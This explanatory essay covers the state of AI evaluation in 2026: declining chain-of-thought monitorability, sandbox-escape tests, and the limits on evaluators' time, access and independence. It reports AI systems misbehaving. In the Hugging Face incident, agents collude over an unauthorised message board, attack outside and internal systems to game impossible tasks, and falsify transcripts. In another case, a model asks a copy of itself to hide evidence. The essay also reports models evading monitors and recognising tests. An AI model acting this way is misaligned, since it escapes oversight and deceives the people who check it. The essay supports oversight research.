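Most leading models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads this text can sometimes detect a plan to cheat or deceive before the model carries it out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in the method but warns that it might be fragile.

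The method works only if the model has to write down its reasoning to do anything difficult, and if what it writes reflects what drives its actions. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

Models have become much better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) measured this ability with a version of METR's time horizon. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, meaning that it could solve about half of the problems that take people that long. The horizon was doubling about once a year, and the researchers predicted that it could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

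GPT-6 Astra passed the seven-minute mark within months and may already have reached 30 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. An increase from three minutes to about 20 is 2.7 doublings, or almost three years of growth at the earlier rate. AISI also found that Astra, without writing out any steps, solved competition math problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only problems that would take them six minutes.

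The estimate for Astra is rough because the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. The usual fit to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers considered this unrealistic, so they added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed Astra would fail them all, which reduced the horizon to 19 minutes. At 80% success, the same method gives about a minute and a half.

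Readers of the post disagreed about how dangerous this is. One argued that a few minutes of hidden planning would be enough to look for ways around oversight, especially since a model could repeat it throughout a long task. Another thought that even an hour was too little for ambitious plans, if the monitors were good and the model had not underperformed when it was measured.

### What makes written reasoning less reliable

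Models are also getting better at controlling how they write their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI treated models' poor control over their reasoning as good news for monitoring. Shivam reports in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* that the 13 models in that study followed instructions about how to write their reasoning between 0.1% and about 15.4% of the time. On later tasks of the same kind, with reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. AISI found that recent models still struggle to keep following such instructions when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. The models in these tests were told what to leave out, so the results don't show how often a model would hide something on its own.

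OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to improvements in pretraining and some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Developers will find these methods difficult to avoid because they use most of them to make models more capable. OpenAI expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

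Developers could also make written reasoning less reliable by accident. If a penalty for taking shortcuts also applies to what a model writes in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by taking the same shortcuts without mentioning them. Anyone who counted only the mentions would then think the training had worked. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI does not train against its models' written reasoning, because such training would pressure a model to conceal its intentions.

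Even complete reasoning can mislead a monitor. In a simulation by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra checked the records of runs in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. Exame reports that OpenAI has not explained why. A plausible justification in the reasoning might lead a monitor to overlook an action it would otherwise have flagged. Models from the same family may also share blind spots.

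Monitoring only a model's actions also has limits. AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model without safeguards.

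The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. Bakker and Anwar chose three models whose reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, and the training made monitoring more effective in all three. The method avoids rewarding the model for passing a monitor's check, since such a reward could teach it to fool the monitor. Tests on frontier models are still needed to show whether the method can keep up with the pressures that OpenAI describes. After Astra's release, Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now", as The Stack reports.

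### When the test itself causes harm

The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 began as an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

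OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents ran with reduced safeguards and broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure. Evaluators often reduce safeguards in tests of dangerous capability because a low score might otherwise mean only that the model refused. A model may therefore have the fewest restrictions when evaluators ask it to do the most dangerous things.

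According to a timeline cited in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, OpenAI had a warning weeks earlier, when models in training cooperated to cheat on impossible tasks. The company fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days agents had rebuilt their means of communication.

The incident also weakened the evidence investigators use. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one people get.

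### What it would mean if the misconduct stopped

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct partly reassuring. The model broke rules fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported it, which suggests that the company would also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. But METR could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to evade detection. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by a model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct.

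The difficulty is that monitors record only the misconduct they catch:

rate of flagged misconduct = actual rate × share that monitors catch

Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The actual rate of misconduct would be unchanged if, hypothetically, monitors caught 80% of Sol's misconduct but only 40% of Astra's. Such a large drop in detection is not the most likely explanation, because Forkast reports that Astra's misconduct is easier to detect from its actions alone than Sol's. But the number of flags can't show whether misconduct fell without a separate estimate of the share that monitors catch.

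Evaluators can estimate that share by telling a model to misbehave and counting how often the monitors notice. But a model could deliberately make its misconduct easy to catch, which would make the monitors look better than they are. Evaluators could avoid this problem by also testing the monitors on records of known misconduct by other models, though those models may hide it differently.

More realistic tests would help with evaluation awareness. OpenAI replays past conversations and coding tasks with a new model in place of the old one, which gives the model fewer clues that it is in a test. Transformer reports that in about 0.25% of cases on coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. If a later model did well in artificial tests but worse in these replays, its good results would probably depend on recognising the tests.

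Interpretability could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes. If a model wrote less often that it suspected a test, but researchers found that its internal recognition of tests stayed strong, they would know that it hadn't become less aware. They could also try to suppress that recognition through steering, which means altering the model's internal activity. In 2025, Hua, Qin and colleagues used steering to make models that recognised tests act as if they were in real use. If a model behaved worse after steering, its earlier good behaviour depended at least partly on recognising the test. If it behaved just as well, that would be evidence of better conduct, provided the researchers had suppressed the right signal.

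A model's training history also matters, since misconduct could disappear because training discouraged it or because training rewarded hiding it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, interview staff and reproduce the behaviour. The most informative experiments would remove parts of the training data and test whether the behaviour changes.

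Apollo Research began a four-month assessment inside OpenAI in November 2026 that combines several of these approaches. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert oversight, whether strong tests can provoke them to try, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. Finding no attempts would mean much more if Apollo also found that training had not rewarded concealment and that monitors could detect it. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot establish this, because evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

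## Whether evaluators get enough time, access and independence

Developers decide who may test an unreleased model, how long the testers have and what they may publish. Part of the lag in evaluation is therefore institutional, and companies or governments could remove that part without any advance in the science of testing.

### Testing windows before release

In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often have to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and they reach its usage limit before they can finish a thorough evaluation.

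METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025, according to the copy of its report in Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. Similar figures for 2026 are hard to find. METR's June summary on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the model versions and documents that OpenAI provided, but not how long METR had them. The claim that testing windows have shrunk therefore rests mainly on what testers told Axios, and outsiders can't tell how much they have shrunk without published dates.

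Usage caps can limit testing as much as short deadlines do. Suppose a run in METR's time-horizon suite takes four hours on average and the developer allows 40 runs at once. The suite's 1,000 or so runs then take about four days. If four testers share that allowance equally, each needs 17 days to finish the suite, and a tester with only a week has to drop more than half of the runs. Testers in a hurry also have less time for elicitation, so their results are more likely to understate what the model can do.

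### Why release can be too late

Testing just before release works best for misuse by customers, who can't use a model until it comes out. But a thief can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, and a model can sabotage research or speed it up while only the developer's staff are using it. METR made this argument in a January 2025 post, listed in its *Updates*, where it called pre-deployment testing an inadequate framework for managing AI risk.

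Anthropic's recent models show how long the gap between the end of training and release can be. The Indian Express reports that the first of the three unreleased models METR examined finished training in July 2026. It was still unreleased when METR published its findings on 5 November. An evaluator who got access four weeks before release could not have started testing it until October, more than two months after training ended. Before then, Anthropic's staff could use the model to help build its successors.

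Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, concludes that outsiders should test models during training. "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already," he wrote in a post that Axios quotes. The Hugging Face incident supports his claim, since OpenAI's agents did the damage during an internal test. METR took a small step in this direction with GPT-5 by also assessing whether modest further development of the model could be dangerous. It added that developers should ideally do this themselves, before or during training, because they know their training plans.

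Testing during training is hard to do well because the model keeps changing. If a training run lasts 12 weeks and a full evaluation takes two weeks, one team can complete at most six rounds, and each result describes a model that is already two weeks out of date. Early results will also understate what the finished model can do, because the model being tested has yet to go through later stages of training. A developer could run a few quick tests often and the full suite only when scores jump, but quick tests are more likely to miss an ability that requires careful elicitation.

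Giving outside groups access to unfinished models also creates a security risk, because each group is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. Testing earlier also does not make the test itself safe. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

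### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is an example of deeper access. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to METR's report, which uncutnews.ch published in German translation as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic had started the process with METR earlier that year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

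METR got most of the data it asked for. As thezvi quotes from the report, this included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- past gains in the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning
- figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents
- staff surveys and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously

METR interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees on agreed topics, which excluded particularly sensitive ones, and Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the acceleration met METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis. Their help made it possible to do the work in 11 weeks, but METR relied partly on the company it was studying to find and prepare the evidence.

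METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

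Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that details of what drives the speed-up were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and because publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

The safety reason is plausible, since evidence of what accelerates research also shows how to accelerate it. That is a reason not to publish the full report, but doesn't rule out showing it in confidence to a second evaluator or a government. thezvi thinks Congress should want to see it, and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion to subpoena Anthropic.

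### The disputed threshold

While METR was at Anthropic, the two organisations were also assessing whether the company had crossed its threshold for a doubling of the pace of progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that it had not, but Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate.

METR, which also read the private version, found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. METR thought the company might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who had worked on the question leaned towards thinking it had not, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

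Ajeya Cotra concluded in November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is compatible with this more cautious view about July, because METR's newer evidence ran to October and included better models.

Anthropic's own position changed within two weeks, in the documents for its stock-market listing and in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the results of its safety tests:

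| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's stated position |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had already missed one until afterwards, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | It did not think Claude Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and what it expected of future models |

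The last of these statements came in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It is consistent with the previous day's statement, which concerned a single model. Anthropic's policy also counts a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed. Counting expected doublings is sensible, because benchmark scores show faster research only after that research has produced a better model, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that the company did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and that forecasts for future models were among the material METR could not share.

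Almost four months passed between 15 July and Anthropic's announcement. If time horizons double every four months, they roughly doubled in that time. About 12 weeks of that time passed between the August risk report and METR's published review, and Anthropic finished training at least two more models in those weeks. The review of Anthropic's February report was also slow. METR (2026) published it on 8 May and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case on automated research.

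The delay matters because Anthropic had planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time it reached the threshold. On 10 November, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having reached it.

### How independent evaluators are

Outside evaluators in the United States still depend largely on AI companies inviting them to test models. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. He attributes short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report, or refuses to test on bad terms, risks being denied access to the next model.

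Money is less of a problem for METR, but it can't buy access to unreleased models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free use of their models. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

Confidentiality agreements also limit what evaluators can publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's posts on both GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and the review did not change METR's conclusions on Sol. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

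METR had more freedom at Anthropic because it could publish its overall conclusions even if the company disliked them. However, it still could not publish most of the evidence. Under such an agreement, an evaluator can warn the public, but a company that disputes the warning can withhold the evidence outsiders need to judge who is right.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside staff who work within a company for long periods, with access similar to an employee's. They wouldn't have to negotiate over each new model, and they could start testing a model before it is finished. Dario Amodei proposed them in September 2026 and suggested METR for the role. Sam Altman supported the idea. McCandlish describes Anthropic's plans for embedded evaluators as separate from the 11-week assessment.

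Evaluators on shorter visits have already found problems that a test of a finished model would miss. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. In October, it reported more after a three-week exercise at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. In one pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information on how they used and monitored AI.

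The pilot shows that rival companies will accept the same kind of review when they choose to take part. It is less clear that they would all accept permanent evaluators. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's first listing document as showing that the company will admit embedded evaluators on its own but leaves the rest of its plan for pacing AI to industry-wide action. Anthropic's internal Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

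Evaluators who work inside a company for months may come to share its assumptions. Rotating them would help, though each new evaluator would need time to learn the company's systems. Evaluators also need the company's permission to stay, and fixing that would require a right of access that the company can't withdraw after a bad result.

### Access by law

A draft report commissioned for California's government recommended third-party evaluations in March 2025. Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report* recounts that the draft drew on the history of the tobacco and energy industries, where companies knew more about the risks than the public did. SB 53, the law California adopted that September, does not require outside evaluation, but it makes large developers publish the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new frontier model. Developers must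 also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the reporting covers the period before release.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them and test them against attacks. Under Article 92, the European Commission can request access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it if the developer's information is insufficient or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. These enforcement powers were due to apply from August 2026. They allow regulators to investigate a model but don't guarantee that every new model is independently tested before its developer starts using it.

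A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is long enough to run METR's suite and slightly longer than the 25 days OpenAI needed to reach its conclusion about Astra. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer could take part and give the government much less time. The period is also counted back from public release, so a company could use a model internally for months before the government saw it.

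### What better access would not fix

Better access would remove most of the delay that comes from arranging tests, sharing a capped connection and waiting for a company to publish its report before reviewing it. In the threshold dispute, evaluators already inside Anthropic could have examined the evidence while the company wrote its August report, which might have saved much of the 12 weeks. They could also have tested the July model as soon as its training ended.

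They might still have disagreed about the answer. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The confidence interval for the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. Each new model adds only one point to the trend, so even an evaluator with perfect access would have to wait for more models or find a better measure.

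METR objected to the staff survey in Anthropic's February case and criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The case's weaknesses were not mainly about access either. Outside reviewers can catch such mistakes, and sooner if they see a draft, but someone still has to collect better evidence.

Anthropic had more access to its own models and data than any outsider could expect, but it noticed an acceleration only after it had happened.
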